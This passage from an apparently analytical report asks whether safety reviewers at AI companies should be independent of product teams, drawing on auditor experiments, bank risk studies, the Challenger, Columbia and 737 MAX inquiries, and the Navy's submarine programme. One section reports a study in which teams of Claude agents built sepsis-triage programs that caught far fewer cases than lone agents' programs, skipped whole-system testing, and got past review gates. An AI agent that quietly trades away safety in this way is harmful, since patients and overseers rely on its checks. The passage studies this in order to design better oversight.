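In a third experiment, another 112 people did a similar task, but the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them, and others talked with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The valuations again favored the side the agent worked for. Agents who never met their client leaned that way by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could have been chance. When offered a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, 57% of agents took it, but only 25% of all agents were that close.

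The two sets of results suggest different remedies. Repeat checks and accuracy bonuses can work on an auditor who knows a report is false. Moore and colleagues doubt that harsher penalties would have much effect on an auditor who believes the report, since people can't correct a bias they underestimate. Keeping the reviewer from taking a side would probably help more. At an AI company, that could mean that the person who helps write the case for a launch doesn't also judge the safety evidence.

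### Knowing what the boss wants to hear

Psychologists use the word "accountability" for the expectation that you will have to justify your judgement to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research on when this expectation reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. In an interview published by Government Executive in 2017, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

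For accountability to be useful, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect, must not know what that audience thinks, and must not feel pressed to defend something they have already said or done. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) designed an experiment around these distinctions in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. Their model predicts that people who know the audience's views will move towards them, because this takes the least effort, while people who don't know them will try to anticipate objections and so think more flexibly.

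On this account, a reviewer who reports to the email assistant's product owner is in a poor position, because everybody knows the owner wants to launch on the 20th. If the reviewer passed an earlier version, a failure now may also require an awkward explanation. The reviewer would do better if they knew, before choosing the attacks, that they would answer to a committee that hadn't revealed its opinion.

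Auditing offers some evidence that whom a checker answers to affects their findings. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to people in their own firm.

The National Academies, in a discussion of how to hold analysts to account, accept that an audience may change what analysts think or only what they say. The difference matters for reviewers because a confidential route to the board would bring out doubts they still hold privately, but reviewers who no longer have doubts would give the board the same reassurance they gave the product owner. The private valuations in the buyer and seller experiments suggest that this loss of doubt is a real problem, and whistleblower rules don't deal with it.

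*Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead managers to stress either the most accurate information or the information acceptable to the group they felt they answered to. In a separate risk department where people admire whoever finds the most problems, a reviewer may start to overstate problems. This could cause needless delays, which were the main drawback of separate review in the theory.

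### Internal auditors who report to the board

Experiments with real internal auditors give less support than one might expect to Schuett's proposal that they report to the board.

In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested the effect of reporting lines on 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors rated fraud risk lower when they reported to the board's audit committee than when they reported to management, the opposite of the arrangement's intended effect. They saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk to the committee. Perhaps they expected managers to resent it, since a warning to directors can start an investigation into a problem that a manager could have corrected quietly.

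Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) found a more complicated result in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*. They gave 79 internal auditors from the gambling industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. They varied the reporting line and whether the company used internal audit as a training ground, where future managers spend a few years before moving on.

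When auditors hoped to move into management, those who reported to senior management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the audit committee. When auditors had no such hope, the reporting line made no significant difference to their assessments. An AI company that moves its reviewers out of the product group should also consider which jobs those reviewers move to next, because a reviewer who hopes to run a product in two years has a reason to please the people who run products now.

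Unexpectedly, the auditors made more favourable recommendations about the investment to the audit committee than to management, even though it was management that wanted the investment. Hoos and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman, in which internal auditors were less objective when they expected promotion into senior management. Giving the audit committee more power made these auditors even less objective.

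These experiments used written cases in which the auditors risked nothing real, and a low fraud rating on such a case isn't necessarily wrong. But several contrary findings now come from experienced professionals. At the least, a company can't assume that changing whom its reviewers report to will make them speak freely. It would be better to find out what they fear, since it could be the directors.

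### Bond ratings and the issuers who pay for them

Statistical studies cover decisions with real money at stake, but they lack random assignment. Credit rating agencies are a useful case because the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates its risk. An AI company that pays an outside auditor to assess its model is in much the same position.

In their review of other audit markets, Duflo and colleagues describe Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake. Since the companies were the same, differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap. It could still reflect some harshness at the agency paid by investors, as in the experiment with the accounting cases.

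They also describe a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments built from pools of loans. The agency's surveillance team judged these more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The size of the difference also predicted later downgrades. This is about the closest the ratings evidence comes to the choice facing an AI company, because both teams had the same employer. However, the surveillance team may have had newer information, which would have helped it regardless of whom it answered to.

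### Risk officers in the 2007–08 crisis

Banks offer a larger test, since many had a chief risk officer before the financial crisis and some of these officers had far more standing than others. In *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul (2015) notes that failures in banks' governance and risk management have come to be seen as key causes of the crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected data by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised their risk staff, and used it to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. Banks with a high score in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In a later version of the study, which followed banks from 1995 to 2010, those with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns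 during it, as well as lower tail risk, meaning less exposure to rare but very large losses.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) used a sample of up to 372 US banks to compare those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Banks where the officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis.

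Careful banks may choose strong risk officers because they are careful, which makes it hard to isolate the officers' own effect. Suppose that 10% of 100 cautious banks and 30% of 100 bold ones suffer a disaster, regardless of whom their risk officers report to. Suppose also that the risk officer reports to the board at 80 of the cautious banks but only 20 of the bold ones. Disasters would then strike 14% of the banks whose risk officer reports to the board and 26% of the others, even though the reporting line has no effect.

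To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profitability, other aspects of governance and how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on performance. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture between banks, and allowed for the possibility that past losses had caused a bank to strengthen its controls. A permanently cautious culture therefore can't explain their result, but the arrival of a more cautious chief executive could, if that person both cut risky lending and promoted the risk officer.

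The index also mixes independence with strength, so it has the same limitation as the Gujarat package. A bank could score well because its risk staff were numerous and senior, not only because they were independent. The comparison by Aebi and colleagues addresses whom a checker answers to more directly, but it covers only one crisis, and a bank that gives its risk officer direct access to directors has probably done other sensible things as well.

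Another problem is that Aebi and colleagues measured what happened to shareholders. Banks with good risk officers lost less of their own money. The most serious risks of AI would fall largely on people outside the company, and a risk officer whose job is to protect the company might do little about those risks.

Later work on banks concerns policy-setting, the first of the three jobs. *Risk governance* examines US bank holding companies whose boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite, the amount of risk a bank is willing to take. These banks improved significantly on headline measures of performance. They adopted the practices after regulators had intervened, so natural caution is a weaker explanation here. But regulators who demand one reform usually demand others at the same time, and those could also explain the improvement. If the result holds, it supports having the board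 set the limits, as it did at the invented company.

### Teams of AI agents

Social shirking, in which each checker relies on the others, is hard to isolate in a company, where people also worry about pay, promotion and what their colleagues think of them. Studying AI agents removes pay as a factor. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

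In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In one version, a single agent did all the work. In the team version, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

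The teams often gave up far more safety than lone agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. It was smaller on the second task, which was to build a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

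Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap with dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the project manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. In several versions, a coder's part didn't count as finished until a reviewer had approved it, which gave each reviewer a small-scale power to block release. None of this worked reliably. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't help much either, nor did requiring coders to escalate their concerns to the manager.

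On that task, it helped to make one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out, at the start, what safety required. The table gives average gains across the five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over an ordinary team, sepsis task | Gain, news task |
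|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 4.3 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points (could be chance) |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |

For a company designing a release process, the most interesting result is that the review gates failed. Agents in the ordinary teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to see the harm. When they did see it, they were less likely to fix it. A reviewer can do a good job of checking one module while nobody checks what happens when the modules run together.

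On the sepsis task, these differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and lone agents. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could be chance. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so even the 84% doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap. Both figures also depend on another Claude model's judgement of which behaviours occurred in the transcripts.

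The safety lead had responsibility and power but not much independence, since it was one of the eight coders. The experiment is therefore better evidence for putting one person in charge of the whole product's safety than for moving that person to another department. Another set of tasks came closer to testing separation. Teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation had authority over the team. With this lead in place, the Opus 4.1 teams' proposals scored better on ethics than a lone agent's. The other models mostly started with a smaller gap between teams and lone agents.

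The numbers shouldn't be applied to human organisations. An agent that reads "you are responsible for safety" tends to act on it, while an employee with those words in a job title may have a manager who clearly wants something else. The agents had no product owner, appraisal or career, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a reporting line. It does suggest that checks can lapse even when nobody gains from it, and that adding reviewers won't necessarily fix the problem.

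A higher safety score isn't always better, because a program can catch more sepsis by treating many patients who don't have it. Srinivasan and colleagues used the lone agent's choice as their target, which is a reasonable standard but not the only possible one. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the models, though a company wouldn't normally want to publicize a 59-point gap in its strongest model. The results apply most directly to companies that now use teams of agents to build and check software.

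### Where the experiments and the statistics agree

The experiments are better than the banking studies at identifying causes. In Gujarat, a random draw changed who chose and paid the auditor, and the auditors' reports changed as a result. In the buyer and seller experiments, people were randomly assigned to one side of a deal, and their private opinions shifted toward that side. But these experiments involved routine measurements and small sums, while the banking studies cover the rare, enormous losses that matter most for frontier AI.

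Both kinds of evidence support keeping checkers somewhat separate from the people who profit from a favourable answer. The evidence is strongest on who hires and pays the checker, where the Gujarat trial and the comparisons of bond ratings agree. It is weaker on whom the checker reports to. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the crisis, but internal auditors softened their fraud ratings when they reported to the board's committee. This may be because a chief risk officer has a department and a senior position, while an ordinary internal auditor may have to work next week with the manager named in the report. If so, a reviewer would need standing and protection as well as a line to the board.

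None of these researchers gave a veto to one group of human reviewers and withheld it from another. The Gujarat regulator could close any plant in the trial, so the experiment measured the effect of better information, not of the power to close plants. The AI reviewers could refuse to approve a coder's work, but no product owner was pressing them to approve it.

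## What accident inquiries found about safety offices without power

Researchers can't experiment with launches that might kill a crew, but investigators can study an accident afterwards. An official inquiry can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, so it can establish who knew what, sometimes to the minute, and where a warning stopped. It can't show how often the same arrangement works, because safe flights don't lead to inquiries. NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times before losing Challenger in 1986, and another 87 times before losing Columbia in 2003.

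Those safe flights are also weak evidence for the arrangement. By the rule of thumb used for the 500 attacks, 87 flights without a loss are compatible with a true risk as high as 3/87 per flight, or about 1 in 29.

### Challenger and the half-hour caucus

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the joints between booster segments as parts with no backup, whose failure could kill the crew. After a seal on another booster joint eroded badly in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal reason not to fly. He then waived it six times in a row. The officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

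The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, used testimony to reconstruct the day before the launch. On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, met that afternoon and agreed that the cold was dangerous.

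By 5:45 p.m. they were on the phone to Marshall. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, understood them to be asking for a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme from another centre. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into, and he didn't tell Aldrich.

A longer call began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's seal specialists, explained that cold rubber would close the gap more slowly, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's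 advice.

Hardy's remark gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Its managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. they recommended launching.

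Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. At the launch site, Thiokol's representative, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay after the call and was told it wasn't his concern. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready. On the ladder of powers, the release gate had become an escalation, because the launch would go ahead unless the doubters won the argument. A few hours before lift-off, managers at another contractor, Rockwell, were worried about ice on the launch pad and told NASA that they could not assure it was safe to fly. NASA's managers didn't take this as a no. The commission also found Rockwell's position ambiguous, which suggests that a reviewer should have to answer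 "go" or "no-go".

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their answer to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol was therefore in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors whom factories hired and paid. The difference was that Thiokol knew the danger and could probably have stopped the launch by sticking to its first answer.

### The safety staff nobody called

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the call held the evening before the Challenger launch, and the team that managed the countdown had no safety representative.

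At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle. The chief engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety but had only 20 staff. One of them spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. NASA had also let Marshall's safety workforce shrink as the number of flights grew.

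The commission thought that a properly working safety organisation could have prevented the accident. Its best evidence was a trend in seal damage that nobody had plotted. One of the first nine flights had damage or leakage at the seals between booster segments, compared with more than half of the next sixteen. Wiley Bunn, who ran the reliability office at Marshall, agreed that his staff had the data and that the trend would have been obvious if they had assembled it properly. An office with more independence but just as few staff might still have missed it.

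NASA also had outside reviewers on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The panel had studied the shuttle since 1971. Its members didn't answer to Marshall, but they had a whole space programme to watch, and the commission found no sign that they had ever examined the design of the booster joint, the part that failed.

### Vaughan's rival account

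According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission found that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a "predictable accident". The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the case for about nine years and came to a different view. In an interview with Davies (1996) about her resulting book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argued that actions that looked like violations had been consistent with NASA's rules.

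In Vaughan's account, engineers who found a damaged seal would study it, conclude that the joint still had a margin of safety, and record the damage as an acceptable risk through the official procedure. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how it becomes ingrained through a mix of production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. Waivers were a routine part of this process, though to an outsider they sound like permission to cut corners. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan recalls that her early mistakes about the case led her to find mistakes in the documentary record.

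The two accounts overlap. The commission also found that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the joint's fault as an acceptable flight risk. The accounts differ over whether managers broke the rules, and the commission has the stronger case on one point, because NASA required project offices to tell the programme's managers about launch constraints and Marshall hadn't done so. But NASA's reporting requirements were scattered across many documents, and a 1983 change had removed much of what projects had to report. Mulloy testified that the seals were an issue for his own level of management and that he saw no reason to take them higher, which sounds more like Vaughan's account than a cover-up.

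If Vaughan is right, moving the safety staff to another department would have helped less than the commission hoped. An independent reviewer who opened the files in 1985 would have found several years of signed analysis explaining why the damage was acceptable. To disagree, the reviewer would have needed new tests or a limit that the project couldn't waive itself. The same could happen at an AI company that compares each model's test results only with those of its last released model.

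### Columbia and the safety staff who were in the room

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the Administrator. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the head of this office set policy without directing the safety staff at NASA's centres, whose funding still came mostly from the programmes they checked. Programmes "bought" safety services, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received.

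One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process. Before each launch this person organised a safety review for headquarters, which meant giving an independent opinion of their own work. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this wasn't true in practice.

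In January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, so the team had to show that the crew was in danger without images that might have confirmed the danger. The engineers relied on a computer model designed for debris about 1/400th the size of the foam. Their briefing took 40 minutes, and the managers running the mission received a three-minute version. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

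Unlike in 1986, safety staff were present throughout, including on the team that managed the mission. The board found them "largely silent". It blamed this on their lack of resources and their inability to do their own analysis, which meant they could only approve the programme's conclusions or argue in a meeting against people who knew more. Some engineers were worried, but they emailed colleagues about it and never wrote to the managers in charge. Attending meetings isn't enough if reviewers have no findings of their own to present.

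The board also adopted much of Vaughan's explanation, including the statement that NASA had "normalized" foam strikes. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Vaughan was one of the experts the board consulted. Vaughan later wrote about the experience in *NASA Revisited*.

### An independent technical authority, on paper and in use

The board wanted NASA to take some decisions away from the shuttle programme. Warwick quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would write the technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It alone could grant waivers. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have imposed a constraint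 and then lifted it six times. The board based the idea partly on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which it admired.

NASA first gave this authority to senior specialists called technical warrant holders. They had their own budgets and managers, and relied on "trusted agents", engineers who worked for the warrant holders while also working on projects. The agency asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to look for weaknesses in the plan. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, listed about 250 ways it could go wrong. The authority might approve something unsafe. It might block safe work or take too long, and either would reduce support for it. It might also make good decisions that had little effect on what engineers built.

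Dulac and colleagues then simulated the shuttle programme, including budgets, staff experience, launch pressure and the authority's reputation. They ran the model 200 times, varying the authority's settings by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although its influence slowly declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem. In the other runs, its influence rose briefly and then collapsed, usually because it lacked resources or support. Accidents followed, and the simulated agency put more money into safety, but by then the authority had too little credibility to use the money well and approved many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

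These proportions depend on the ranges the researchers chose, so they aren't a forecast for NASA. The authority's own programme also paid for part of the work. The results on warning signs are more useful. A growing number of waivers gave a warning only after risk had started to climb sharply, while a backlog of incidents under investigation gave an earlier one. The researchers suggested that difficulty in recruiting the best engineers would also give an earlier warning, because those engineers tend to know which jobs carry influence.

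They also found that the authority's warrant holders were protected from budget and schedule pressure, but the trusted agents who supplied much of their information were not. An AI company would have the same problem if its independent review board relied on safety tests by engineers who spent half the week preparing the launch.

In 2006, NASA moved the authority from the warrant holders to engineering managers at its centres. That June, its chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July.

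One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, but his override was very different from the one in 1986. Although the reviewers still had no veto, Griffin had heard the objections directly from the officials who held them, gave his reasons in public, and would have taken the blame for a failure.

### The 737 MAX

Dulac and colleagues also used an earlier version of their model to study contracting. In the model, handing more work to contractors hardly changed the risk until NASA could no longer oversee that work, and then the risk rose steeply. Aviation regulators face a similar problem because they have too few engineers to check every part of every airliner.

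The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing chose, paid and managed these employees, but they were supposed to act for the FAA on certification questions.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and judged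 the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the company knew about the test, but none told the agency. In other cases, these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA.

Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, while they were working on the 737 MAX. According to results a whistleblower gave the committee, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People under pressure may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower. But Boeing collected the answers two years before the first crash, which is an advantage over most accident evidence.

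The committee also described FAA managers who sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical specialists, including over how well the aircraft protected its rudder cables from engine debris. These specialists worked for the government, so Boeing could not fire them.

The FAA's decisions between the two 737 MAX crashes are the hardest to attribute to a lack of independence. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. It had the legal power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after many other countries had.

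### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and lets those employees speak directly to FAA staff. A manager who interferes with their work risks a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's input, and the FAA must review the most critical design features itself before delegating work on them.

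The Act kept delegation in place but also set up a panel of experts. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees, which left less room for interference and retaliation. Retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. The panel also found that some employees doubted they could report a safety problem without suffering for it.

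This result is useful to AI companies because the firm had already changed its organisation chart under heavy pressure. A company can quickly move its reviewers out of the product group, but if people from that group still rank staff for redundancy, the reviewers will know that the group still has influence over their jobs.

### What was missing each time

It would be easy to conclude from these disasters that safety staff need more independence. The cases support that conclusion unevenly.

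| Who might have stopped it | Independent of the people who wanted to proceed? | Did they have the information? | Did they object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's managers, 1986 | No, NASA was a major customer | Yes | Yes, then withdrew |
| Marshall's safety office, 1986 | No, it reported to the hardware's director | It had the data but hadn't analysed the trend | No |
| NASA's senior launch officials, 1986 | Partly, they were outside Marshall but had a schedule to keep | No | No |
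| Shuttle safety staff, 2003 | No, the programme funded them | Only partly | Largely silent |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | No, Boeing employed them | Some did | Some did, inside Boeing |
| The FAA after the first 737 MAX crash | Yes, in law | Yes, including its own risk estimate | It issued instructions but didn't ground the aircraft |

The lack of independence was clearest at Thiokol and Boeing, where people knew something alarming but worked for a company that stood to lose if they said it. NASA's senior officials in 1986 lacked information. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known that Thiokol had recommended against it. Thomas said this after the accident, but Hardy had promised the night before the launch not to go against Thiokol's advice.

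Columbia's safety staff had neither money nor analysis of their own, and it is hard to know whether they would have spoken up if they had. The FAA is the clearest case of a reviewer unwilling to use a power it had. Its legal power to order a halt did no good while its managers preferred to wait, though they may have honestly thought the new instructions were enough.

Willingness to object can also change with the situation. Boisjoly and Thompson argued as hard as anyone could expect, but said nothing when Reinartz asked for further comments. Boisjoly testified that he believed managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers. He also had no separate route to Aldrich. The engineers would have needed less courage if a rule had sent their recommendation to Aldrich in writing, whatever their managers later decided.

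### The hindsight objection

All these findings come from people who already knew the outcome. By 2003, NASA was tracking 5,396 hazards to the shuttle and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those that could destroy it, so any accident was likely to involve something that someone had once worried about. An investigator who starts from the wreckage will find that worry and may judge that managers should have seen it too, although at the time it was one among thousands. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took hindsight bias seriously enough to invite a specialist to speak about it.

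Reviewers had criticised the same structure at NASA before the Columbia accident. In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that NASA's safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. In 1999, a review team again said the offices were not independent enough. In July 2002, seven months before Columbia broke up, another task force told NASA that it had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that safety staff hold one of three "keys" to each launch, so they could stop any flight.

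This reply is more convincing about the structure than about the particular decision. None of those reviewers predicted that foam would destroy a shuttle. Reviewers are also paid to find faults, and most large organisations have probably received similar warnings that no disaster followed. And outside reviewers were not always worried. In 1996, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel found that NASA's plan to hand more of the shuttle's operation to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks.

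The Columbia board compared launch failure rates with and without independent review. Rockets that the non-profit Aerospace Corporation checked for the US Air Force failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets and spent more on preparing them. The board didn't separate these effects, so its comparison doesn't settle how much independent review reduces risk.

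## Industries where reviewers do stop things

In some industries, reviewers routinely hold up work, and few outsiders notice. The US Navy won't send a submarine on sea trials until several offices agree that it is watertight, and a drug company's quality staff can reject a finished batch of medicine. Clinical trials and banks also have reviewers, but with weaker powers.

| | Navy submarines | Clinical trials | Batches of medicine | Bank models (2011 guidance) |
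|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule? | A technical authority outside the building programme | The trial's organisers, in a plan written beforehand | The company, under federal rules, with its quality unit's approval | The bank's board and senior managers, guided by regulators |
| Who builds? | Programme managers and shipyards | The sponsor and investigators, who run the trial | The production department | Model developers |
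| Who checks? | A separate safety and quality office | An outside data monitoring committee | The quality unit | Validators who didn't build the model |
| What if nobody acts? | The submarine stays in port | The trial continues | The batch stays in the warehouse | The model normally waits, with temporary exceptions |
| Who can override? | The Navy's top command | The sponsor or a steering committee | Nobody in production | Control staff can grant exceptions; senior managers can press for them |

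### The Navy's submarine safety programme

On 10 April 1963, the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Inspectors had recently tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the vessel. About 14% of those joints were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 were substandard across the whole submarine, but it went to sea anyway. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Experts still debate the exact sequence of events.

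Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the systems that keep water out of a submarine and return the submarine to the surface if it floods. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, the roughly 40,000 people who work under SUBSAFE's strict rules accept them partly because the programme's scope is narrow.

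Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but they can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. The same authority writes the standards and decides on waivers, so a manager who is running late can't waive a standard. The Columbia board wanted a similar authority for NASA for this reason. A separate safety and quality assurance office audits the work and can challenge both the managers and the technical authority.

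Certification begins with the contract, which requires the shipyard to follow SUBSAFE rules. Workers record and sign for each weld, material and test. Navy staff and auditors then compare the records with the requirements and inspect a sample of the installed equipment. When the records are complete, the programme manager presents them to a certifying official, with the technical authority and the safety office present. Any of these participants can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Before approving sea trials, the official must confirm that the participants agree and discuss any dissent. A further review follows the trials, and later repairs to critical parts require new records and signatures.

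A missing record blocks certification, however good the work was. The programme also does not accept estimates of the probability of failure, because they are usually impossible to verify. If the invented company's board had required 3,000 attacks under a rule like this, a file with 500 would have been incomplete, and the people at the launch meeting would have had nothing to interpret.

### What the submarine record proves

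By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. By 2023 it had lost only one more, according to Naval Sea Systems Command's *USS Thresher* (2023). That submarine, Scorpion, sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It had no SUBSAFE certificate, and the Navy has never lost a submarine that had one.

This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's success. Leveson lists 15 earlier losses. According to the accident descriptions in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), six of those submarines sank after collisions, one ran aground, and fire and battery explosions destroyed another. Better pipes and valves would probably not have prevented these accidents.

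Losses had also become rarer before the programme began. In the 18 years between the end of the Second World War and the Thresher disaster, the Navy lost two other submarines in service, one to fire and one to a collision, so Thresher was the only loss of the kind that SUBSAFE addresses. At that rate, the Navy would expect to lose about three more in the next 60 years, with a 4% chance of losing none. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a rate based on one sinking is very uncertain, and the fleet changed a great deal as nuclear submarines replaced diesel ones.

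The dates make it hard to credit the separation of duties in particular. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office only in 1985. Reviewers at about that time found complacency, and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. By then certified submarines had gone more than twenty years without a loss, so the strict technical rules may have mattered more than who enforced them.

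Better evidence comes from 2005, when the submarine San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One crew member died, but the hull didn't flood, and the submarine surfaced and returned to port under its own power. The equipment that SUBSAFE covers worked in the kind of emergency it was meant for.

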